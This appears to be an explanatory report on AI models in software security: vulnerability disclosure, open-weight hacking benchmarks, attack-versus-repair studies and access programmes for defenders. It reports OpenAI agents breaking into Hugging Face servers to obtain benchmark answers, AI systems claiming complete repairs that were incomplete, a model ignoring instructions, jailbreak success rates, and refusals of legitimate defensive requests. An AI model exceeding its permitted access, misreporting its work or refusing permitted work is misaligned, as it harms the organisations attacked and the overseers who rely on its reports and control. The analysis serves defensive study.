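The surge then spread well beyond the first partners. Monthly CVE records from all sources rose from 5,649 in April to 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). At least at first, the increase did not reach every organisation that issues CVE numbers. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, written while Mythos was under the June export order, found a recent acceleration at only 24 of the 100 busiest issuers. It also dated an earlier acceleration to October 2022, before AI could have caused it. Monthly totals depend partly on how many reports people can process, because people decide which reports deserve a record and when to publish it.

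Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. One test used the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when it does. Relative to other vendors, those with access fixed these flaws at least about as fast as before, and a slowdown of more than 13% is unlikely. Debian, Red Hat and other Linux distributors also kept shipping fixes for the partners' flaws at their usual speed, typically within a day of publication.

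These tests cover only flaws that somebody had already fixed and disclosed. The one-month update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Most were still secret. The 13 organisations' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month. A long queue of undisclosed flaws could have built up without affecting Mosk's repair times.

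### Why the exploited share fell but the number did not

Publishing more flaws could have helped attackers, who study each announcement and patch for clues. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But Mosk found no clear change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the partners with the 26 large firms.

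Both can be true because the share depends on how many flaws a company publishes. If attackers exploit 7 out of 500 flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the company then publishes 1,400 and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to 0.5%, but its customers face as many exploited flaws as before. The company has also removed 900 more flaws that attackers were not using, which is worthwhile if attackers would have found some of them later.

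The partners' real figures followed this pattern. Both before and after the launch, they published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, while total disclosures rose by at least two thirds. The extra flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a widely used measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, and the number with publicly available exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers may have had more useful flaws than they had time to exploit.

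The numbers are small, so the results are very uncertain. For exploitation within three months, Mosk's margin of error runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. For exploitation within one month, the margin is wider and includes more than a doubling. Mosk treats even the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established", because the group with access contains only 13 organisations and the standard calculation may make the result look more precise than it is. The comparison with Chinese products is especially uncertain because only eight of their flaws were exploited within three months, against 59 for the partners. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to appear much later, a median of 175 days after publication.

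The partners' zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers were already using at publication, stayed at about four a month. Zero-days fell as a share of the partners' flaws, by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the 26 large firms, but this does not show that Mythos was finding flaws before attackers could. A company that finds a flaw by scanning its code did not learn of it from an attack, so adding hundreds of such flaws reduces the zero-day share almost automatically.

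If defenders were finding vulnerabilities before attackers, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too. Mosk expects any fall to take time, because attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September by the time of the launch. With only four zero-days a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

Exploitation was also steady across the software industry. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025, although CVE records had grown by 45% in six months. Mosk uses VulnCheck's catalogue, so the two findings are not fully independent. Still, VulnCheck's count suggests that the flat count at Glasswing's partners was not unusual, which makes it weak evidence that Mythos in particular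 helped. However, among flaws newly confirmed as exploited, the median time since publication fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Independent researchers had to compete with companies that could search their own code with a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers and teams who were credited in 2024 with finding a flaw. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than they otherwise would have, judging by researchers who had worked only on Chinese code. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and were no less likely to be active in a given month.

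This could spread some of the benefit to companies without the model, since experienced people began checking their software instead. The change was small for each person, though. Researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their reports had been gradually falling during 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole decline.

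Outside reports to the partners roughly tripled overall, from 18 to 54 a month per organisation, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Flaws credited to researchers active in 2024 also roughly doubled. The 57% figure therefore compares specialists in the partners' code with other researchers, and does not mean that outside help collapsed. Many of the newcomers may have been using public AI models, but the credits rarely show this.

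### How much of the change was due to Mythos

Anthropic chose its partners because they were large and important, and such companies might have increased their searches anyway. The partners also had other American models that Chinese firms could not use. When Mosk allowed for a change at the partners starting in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from 120% to about 63%. This correction may be too large, because it attributes any effect of the partners' early use of Mythos in March to the older model.

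Relative to Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures were up on February by about 27% in their first month of access and 68% in their second. The biggest increases came after June, by which time OpenAI had its own programme for trusted defenders and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The six-month estimate therefore probably measures the advantage of having several leading American models, with Mythos Preview contributing an important part of it.

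The comparison with the 26 large firms is less exposed to this problem because those firms could use most of the same public models. It gives a smaller increase, about 40%, with weaker statistical support. But some of the 26 had Mythos too. Oracle says it had access to Mythos Preview, and it told customers that its April database updates already contained fixes for flaws found with frontier models such as Mythos. Anthropic says Cloudflare, another of the 26, had found 2,000 bugs with the model by late May. Counting these firms as having no access makes the effect of Mythos look smaller than it was.

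Cloudflare's case also shows how incomplete public records can be. Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare flaws published in April or May, despite the 2,000 bugs. Much of Cloudflare's software runs only on its own computers, so the company can often fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything or publishing a CVE record.

China's stricter disclosure rules are a more obvious difference between the two groups. A constant difference would not distort the comparison, but a crackdown after April 2026 would make the partners' growth look larger. Mosk looked for signs of a crackdown and found that Chinese vendors published more flaws themselves after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46, while the share published through independent organisations barely changed. These figures would not include flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

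Money may matter as much as the model for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that Mythos was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws is harder to establish. Up to $100 million in credits paid for extensive searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch thinks Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which both save people's time.

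The results may not carry over to volunteer projects. Microsoft can assign paid engineers to fix the flaws its own staff find, whereas most flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in November. The Linux Foundation, the only partner devoted mainly to open source, had no lasting rise in disclosures, which averaged 16 a month in the half-year before the launch and 9.5 from June to September. One foundation's records cannot represent thousands of independent projects, but Mosk's estimate rises when the foundation is left out.

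The data also don't show whether or when anyone installed the fixes, so Glasswing's effect on the security of computers in use is still unknown.

### What this means for open weights

Glasswing is good evidence that large software companies with capable staff can use an early model to find and disclose many more serious flaws. It is weaker evidence that their customers suffered fewer attacks. It also doesn't show that early access was better than an immediate public release, because Mosk had no comparison group or period in which Anthropic had published the weights and attackers could freely download them.

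The study provides even less evidence about banning open-weight models that already exist. The Chinese firms could use domestic models throughout, and no company in the study lost access to open weights because of a new law. The Chinese firms' fewer disclosures therefore show what companies may miss without a leading hosted model, even when they have open-weight models.

Excluding Chinese companies also puts people outside China at risk. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, had the most recorded flaws in the Chinese group, and attackers often combine such routers into large networks to launch further attacks. A flaw that the manufacturer misses can therefore endanger people in any country.

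A better test of a ban would compare similar defenders before and after only some of them lost access to open-weight models. The House chairmen's proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work could provide such a test, if researchers recorded how quickly contractors and comparable private companies repaired their software before the rule took effect.

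## How well open-weight models attack and repair software

Restricting a hosted model gives defenders extra time only until someone releases an open-weight model that is about as capable. In 2026, British and American government testers found that open-weight models were several months behind the best hosted ones at hacking. The testers examined attack much more thoroughly than repair, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other.

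### A lag of four to seven months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked the models' hacking skills since 2023. Closed models have always had the best scores. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind by testing one, finding a leading closed model that performs about as well, and comparing their release dates.

In July 2026 it reported on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The results appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

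| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

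The 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience and 8 as needing more than ten years' experience, with the rest in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, so its result isn't due to easy tasks alone.

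The simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It is also unclear from a stall whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The network had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network could be harder to attack.

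AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its results could not be used to predict what would happen next. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

A few months' difference in how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can matter a great deal to defenders. In Commey's illustrative case, selected defenders need nearly five months on average to turn a new model into working protection. Their chance of finishing within t years is 1 − e^(−2.5t), which is 88% for a lag of ten months, 77% for seven and 57% for four. These figures assume that attackers must wait for open weights and cannot steal the closed model or buy access to it.

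### What an attempt costs

AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on the simulated network | about $85 | about $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| One short task, compared with Opus 4.6 | – | $15.17 | $6.12 | – |
| One short task, compared with Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | – | – | $0.28 |

The short-task figures cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies' services, so actual costs may differ.

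One long run with Opus costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro. Cheap attempts are most useful when software can check whether each one succeeded, because nobody has to read the failures. This helps both attackers testing exploits and defenders looking for crashes. It helps less with patches, because a maintainer still has to judge whether each one is safe to release.

### Newer models and the Mythos comparison

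The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, after downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but was well behind the strongest closed American models.

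One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running instructions of its choice. ExploitBench therefore measures how well a model can turn a published patch into an attack, the danger for anyone who updates late. It doesn't measure how well the model finds unknown flaws.

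GLM-5.2 did worse at ordinary programming. In a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. It was also significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own engineering test. Patching a program without breaking it takes engineering skill, so GLM-5.2 may be less useful for repair than its hacking scores suggest, though CAISI did not test this directly.

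Open-weight models improved quickly over the summer. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

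Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Zhipu also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The ledger resembles Anthropic's, and it is likewise unclear how many of the findings maintainers can repair.

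| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Zhipu |

Small differences in the table mean little, because testers set up the benchmark differently. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 24% in the joint assessment. But Zhipu's score more than doubled within two months, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found a similar improvement. It reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

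The House chairmen wrote in their November report that an American developer had found a Chinese open-weight model able to build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The developer was Anthropic and the model was GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building exploits from start to finish without human help. "Comparable" may slightly overstate GLM-5.3's ability. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as coming near the older model, which fits the ExploitBench scores.

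Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. The security research firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That is a drawback for a hospital that wants to let the model work on its systems.

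The chairmen concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to lag six months behind in cybersecurity. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which supports their conclusion for exploits. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag, using an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 in August would be level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both results could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits than at other kinds of hacking. Barry's estimate also makes it less certain that the overall gap is still shrinking.

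### Safeguards

The safeguards on these models did little to hinder the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious requests, but it never refused when asked to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks. Blocking all requests to build exploits would also have hindered maintainers.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. These tests matter less for downloaded weights, because users can remove the safeguards altogether. Zhipu said it would restrict the most sensitive exploit features to approved security partners, but it can enforce that rule only on its own servers.

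The lag between closed and open-weight models may be shorter for ordinary criminals than the tests suggest. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, but a criminal with an ordinary account has to get past those safeguards. The most capable model such a person can use for an attack might already be an open-weight one, even if several closed models are better at hacking.

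### Attack and repair on the same flaws

Most of these tests concern attack. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues compared how well AI systems attacked and repaired the same flaws. They wanted to avoid public benchmarks because a model may have read about the flaw, exploit or patch during training, or may look up the answer during the test. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into servers at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to a benchmark.

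The researchers used five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix at the time. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a modified protocol they built for the study. Seven AI systems, each a model combined with software for running tools, had up to three hours per task to submit either an exploit or a patch. Patches had to keep the program working. The researchers wrote fixed tests that scored each submission from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

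| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher in two environments and lower in three. No system earned any credit for a repair in environments C and D0. Telling the systems where in the code to look made no difference in C and D0 but raised repair scores in three other environments, so finding the faulty code was probably not the main difficulty in C and D0.

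GLM-5.3 did well at both attacking and repairing software. Its attack score of 0.593 was close to the 0.600 of Anthropic's Opus 5, and its repair score of 0.315 was the highest of the seven systems. Kimi K3 scored 0.519 for attack but only 0.130 for repair. GLM-5.3 could therefore be a reasonable choice for volunteers who can't get a leading hosted model, but also for attackers in the same position.

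These scores cannot show that attacking software is easier than repairing it in general. The researchers scored exploits and patches by different criteria, so a 0.5 for attack is not equivalent to a 0.5 for repair. They also chose software they knew well and systems that had done well in earlier security tests. Each environment provided only 12 or 14 paired comparisons.

They separately tested three systems on 209 memory errors that were already public:

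| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it exploited, which makes it look like the most defensive model, although the difference is small enough to be chance. It has a better balance than GPT-5.5 only because it exploited fewer flaws, and GPT-5.5 repaired three more. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs to know both how many flaws it repairs and how many it exploits, since the gap between them could improve without any gain for defenders.

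Attack and repair scores also vary by type of flaw. Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. In tests of weak encryption, by contrast, repair scores were higher than attack scores in both environments. An average over all flaws can hide the types that a model exploits easily but repairs badly.

### Why a passed patch test is weak evidence

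The picture library from the earlier example reserves too little memory for a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high. Suppose an AI model patches it to reject any picture more than 65,536 pixels high. The patch passes the test because it blocks the original malicious picture. But if the attacker turns the picture on its side, its height is within the limit and the multiplication still goes wrong. A proper repair would check whether the result fits before reserving the memory.

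A patch could also pass by rejecting every picture, which would stop the attack but make the library useless. So testers have to check that ordinary pictures still open. They also have to try other ways of reaching the same mistake, because an attacker needs only one that the patch missed.

Heldt and colleagues looked for such misses in 524 test intervals, periods in which the defender's software did not change and the original exploit had stopped working. In 92 of them, about 18%, at least one other exploit succeeded. Some intervals covered work in progress and many came from the same sessions, so this is not the failure rate of finished patches. More versions may also have been vulnerable, since the researchers could count only the exploits they tried.

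In another experiment, AI attackers and defenders took turns on the same software. The attackers could read each patch, as they can in most open-source projects. They won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. But the attacker also won if the patch broke the program or did not build. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins came from getting around the patch.

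The systems' own reports were not a reliable check either. In 9 of 12 nonpublic cases where a system reported a complete repair, the repair scored less than full marks on the external tests. The researchers do not treat this as evidence of deliberate deception, but a maintainer who relied on such a report could release an incomplete fix.

People also make incomplete repairs, as PHP's developers did in October. AI could help by generating many variations of an exploit before a release, but this adds work for maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. Counts of patched flaws, including Anthropic's, would be more informative if they included how many patches needed a second repair.

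### The South Korean bank intrusions

Laboratory tests leave out alarms and security staff, so real attacks are an important check on the test results. In the South Korean bank intrusions of autumn 2026, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House chairmen call the intrusions "an early warning".

The break-ins are well established, but it is less clear how much the model contributed to them. A skilled attacker might have succeeded with the testing tool and a different model, or with older tools and more time. If so, the marginal risk of DeepSeek's model would be small.

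AISI's results suggest that the attacker's model need not have been close to the frontier. V4-Pro was roughly as good as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, on short tasks, and worse on the simulated network. If the attacker used V4-Pro or an earlier DeepSeek model, they breached the banks with AI that was many months behind the best. A lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't protect those who haven't repaired flaws that an older model can exploit.

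The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had probably used DeepSeek through a reseller that sells access to the model running on a server. If so, a South Korean or American ban on downloading weights would have made no difference. Limits on using Chinese models would not have helped either, because criminals can ignore them.

A ban on publishing the weights could have stopped the reseller only if it was running a downloaded copy of the model. If it was passing requests on to DeepSeek's own servers, DeepSeek could have provided the same service while keeping the weights secret. Only China could have imposed such a ban on DeepSeek, and it would have had to do so before DeepSeek published the weights. Even then, the attacker could have looked for another model or another seller.

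Controls on hosted access would have addressed the problem more directly. A reseller can check its customers' identities, keep records and close suspicious accounts. If it doesn't, the developer may see only requests from the reseller and be unable to tell the attacker from an ordinary customer. American laboratories can have the same trouble with intermediaries, so keeping a model hosted prevents misuse only if the companies that sell access also look for it.

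Even if a careful reseller had closed the attacker's account, the attacker could have rented computers and run a copy of V4-Pro, because its weights were already public. That would have taken more money and skill, which might have stopped an opportunist but probably not someone able to break into several large banks within days.

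## When defenders need a model they can run themselves

Providers of hosted models block many hacking requests to stop people like the South Korean attacker, but the same blocks can stop someone who is investigating an attack. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which completed its investigation with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

### Hugging Face's investigation

An intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company shut it out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder was an AI system, which worked at great speed and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team had to put these in order, identify which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It gave the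 work to AI agents, which finished in hours what the company says would usually take days.

The team first sent the material, including large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and completed the analysis. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face mentions the model only for the later analysis. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to its own model evaluations.

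Running the model locally meant that no provider could refuse the work and that the attack data, including the passwords and keys in it, never left the company. These benefits are separate. A local model with strict safeguards could have kept the data private but still refused to read it. Using a hosted model that refused nothing would still have meant sending the data to its provider, so a hospital whose logs contain patients' names might want a local model even if hosted ones stopped refusing.

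Hugging Face did not report how many requests it sent, what share the providers blocked, or how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made. It also did not run the same logs through a hosted model with looser safeguards. Forlini points out that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has a business built around open models. The refusals disrupted a real investigation, but one company's experience can't show how often this happens or whether GLM-5.2 did the work better than a hosted model would have.

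### Why safeguards block defenders

Defenders and attackers often need to ask the same questions. For example, someone trying to remove a hidden program and someone trying to install one both have to know how it survives a restart.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models were more likely to refuse legitimate requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". They refused most often when students wanted to strengthen a system, analyse malware or assess a vulnerability. They also refused more often when students said they were defenders. The study appeared in March, so newer models may behave differently. A competition is also only a rough guide to the requests a hospital would make.

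Providers have good reason to distrust customers' claims that their work is defensive. In 2025 a state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group did this by passing the work off as defensive testing. A provider therefore needs some evidence about its customer from outside the conversation.

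David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded from the Hugging Face case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. But if American providers dropped their safeguards for everyone, they would also help opportunists who can't run a large model themselves. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

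### Access for verified defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen safeguards on the accounts of defenders they have approved. To apply, defenders prove who they are, describe their security work and accept extra conditions.

A volunteer maintainer can apply for the lowest tier of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

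| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible individuals | Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Adults who do authorised defensive work |
| Payment | Any paid plan | An eligible paid plan |
| Identity check | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Required |
| Login security | A second login step, which must resist phishing from 15 December 2026 | A physical security key and another secure login method |
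| Models with looser safeguards | Recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Time to a decision | Target of two days | No target given |

Small open-source maintainers can therefore qualify, though OpenAI warns that approval is not automatic. The picture library's two volunteers would each have to apply to Anthropic, because an individual's approval covers only that person. A maintainer who works under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity to the provider. Maintainers may not need approval for ordinary work, since both companies let any customer use their models to review code and write patches.

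Both tiers cover incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Developing new exploits requires a higher tier, which is open only to organisations. This restriction could matter in a case like PHP's, where only a working exploit showed how urgent the repair was.

In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects, beginning with a few large grants (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI offers $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure (*Trusted Access for Cyber*). Volunteers may benefit mainly through a foundation that applies for them.

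Approval doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI doesn't promise to delete data immediately unless a customer has a separate agreement. An investigator can cancel stolen passwords before sending a log that contains them, but a patient's diagnosis in the log would remain sensitive.

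Small hospitals face another difficulty because they often hire outside investigators. An investigator approved by Anthropic needs a second approval, which takes about a week, to work for clients. OpenAI does not let approved users extend their access to customers, and it refers firms that work for clients to a partner programme.

Some organisations may not get access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules, and the June order showed that a government can also cut off customers who have broken no rules.

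OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion. Earlier approval might have prevented some refusals, but both companies say approved users will still have some requests refused. OpenAI's looser safeguards are off by default, so an investigator has to remember to switch them on.

### An emergency mode

Anthropic's two-day target is quick for a routine application, but the intruder at Hugging Face was inside for only about two days. Neither company's published terms include a faster route for an organisation under attack.

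Such a route could work as follows:

1. Before any attack, a hospital proves its identity and names several people who may declare an emergency.
2. During an attack, one of them declares it and another confirms by telephone, in case the intruder controls the first person's account.
3. The provider immediately loosens its safeguards for the hospital's investigators for, say, 72 hours. They can analyse logs and malware, but the provider still blocks attacks on other systems.
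4. The provider records every request.
5. Reviewers later check that the attack was real, and the hospital loses its access if it lied.

Hospitals already use a similar rule for medical records. In an emergency, a doctor can open the file of a patient they don't normally treat, and somebody checks afterwards whether the doctor had a good reason.

The main danger is that review comes too late to prevent harm. An intruder who took over two approved accounts could use the looser safeguards for three days. Limiting the mode to analysis would help, but an explanation of how an exploit works is also useful to an attacker.

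Recording every request also means storing the hospital's evidence. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep such records in cloud storage they control. That system was not yet generally available under the terms above, and the hosted model would still have to process the evidence.

### A private model that nobody publishes

A laboratory could instead install an unpublished model on a defender's own servers. It would first test the model on old attack logs, with the safeguards set for defensive work, and check that the defender could protect the weights. The defender would then run the model without an internet connection, so the evidence would stay on those servers and no provider could block a request. The laboratory could require the defender to delete the weights when their contract ended.

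The weakness of this arrangement is that the weights could be stolen. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for a hundred. One leak would have much the same effect as publishing the weights. A laboratory might accept the risk of giving them to a few national response teams, but probably not to every hospital.

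Anthropic shares Mythos 5 in a more limited way. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to use it through a tool that scans their code and lists flaws with suggested patches. They can't ask the model to write an exploit, because they never give it instructions directly. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products, including ones for responding to attacks. These tools reduce misuse and need no special hardware, but the customer's data still goes to a hosted model. The tools also help only with tasks their designers foresaw.

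### Downloading a model is easier than running it

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could load about 2% of them at once. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI.

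Kimi K3 can run on less hardware than recommended, though Hyperstack, a cloud company, explains that it runs more efficiently when many accelerators share very fast connections. AMD has run it on eight of its own large accelerators, without trying to maximize speed. One user describes running it on 16 Nvidia H200 accelerators in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. Eight H200s couldn't hold the model's files, because at 141 gigabytes each they would have only 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Even the smaller set-ups are far beyond the reach of a volunteer maintainer, and most small hospitals have nothing like them.

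GLM-5.2 is easier to run, but it still takes substantial hardware. It has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At one byte per parameter, it would need 744 gigabytes of memory, which would fit on a server with eight H200s. Hugging Face, an AI company, has the equipment and engineers to run it.

Smaller models need much less memory. Commey notes that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, published in 2025, runs on one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes. Both are much older than GLM-5.2. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family would have been enough to analyse the attack. This is probably the most useful question for small organisations, but it can't be answered from Hugging Face's account, which describes only the company's work with GLM-5.2.

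A small team can rent accelerators, but then it has to trust the cloud company with its evidence. It also needs someone who can get the model working. The user with 16 H200s tried two programs for running Kimi K3, and one failed because of a memory bug. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a local model before an attack.

### Comparing the options

The emergency mode and the private model in the table are possible arrangements, not services that Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes offer.

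| | Verified hosted access | Emergency mode | Private model on own servers | Open weights on own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed during an attack | Immediate if approved beforehand, otherwise days | Minutes if enrolled beforehand | Immediate once installed | Immediate once installed |
| Confidentiality | Provider receives the evidence and usually keeps it | Provider receives and records the evidence | Evidence stays inside | Evidence stays inside |
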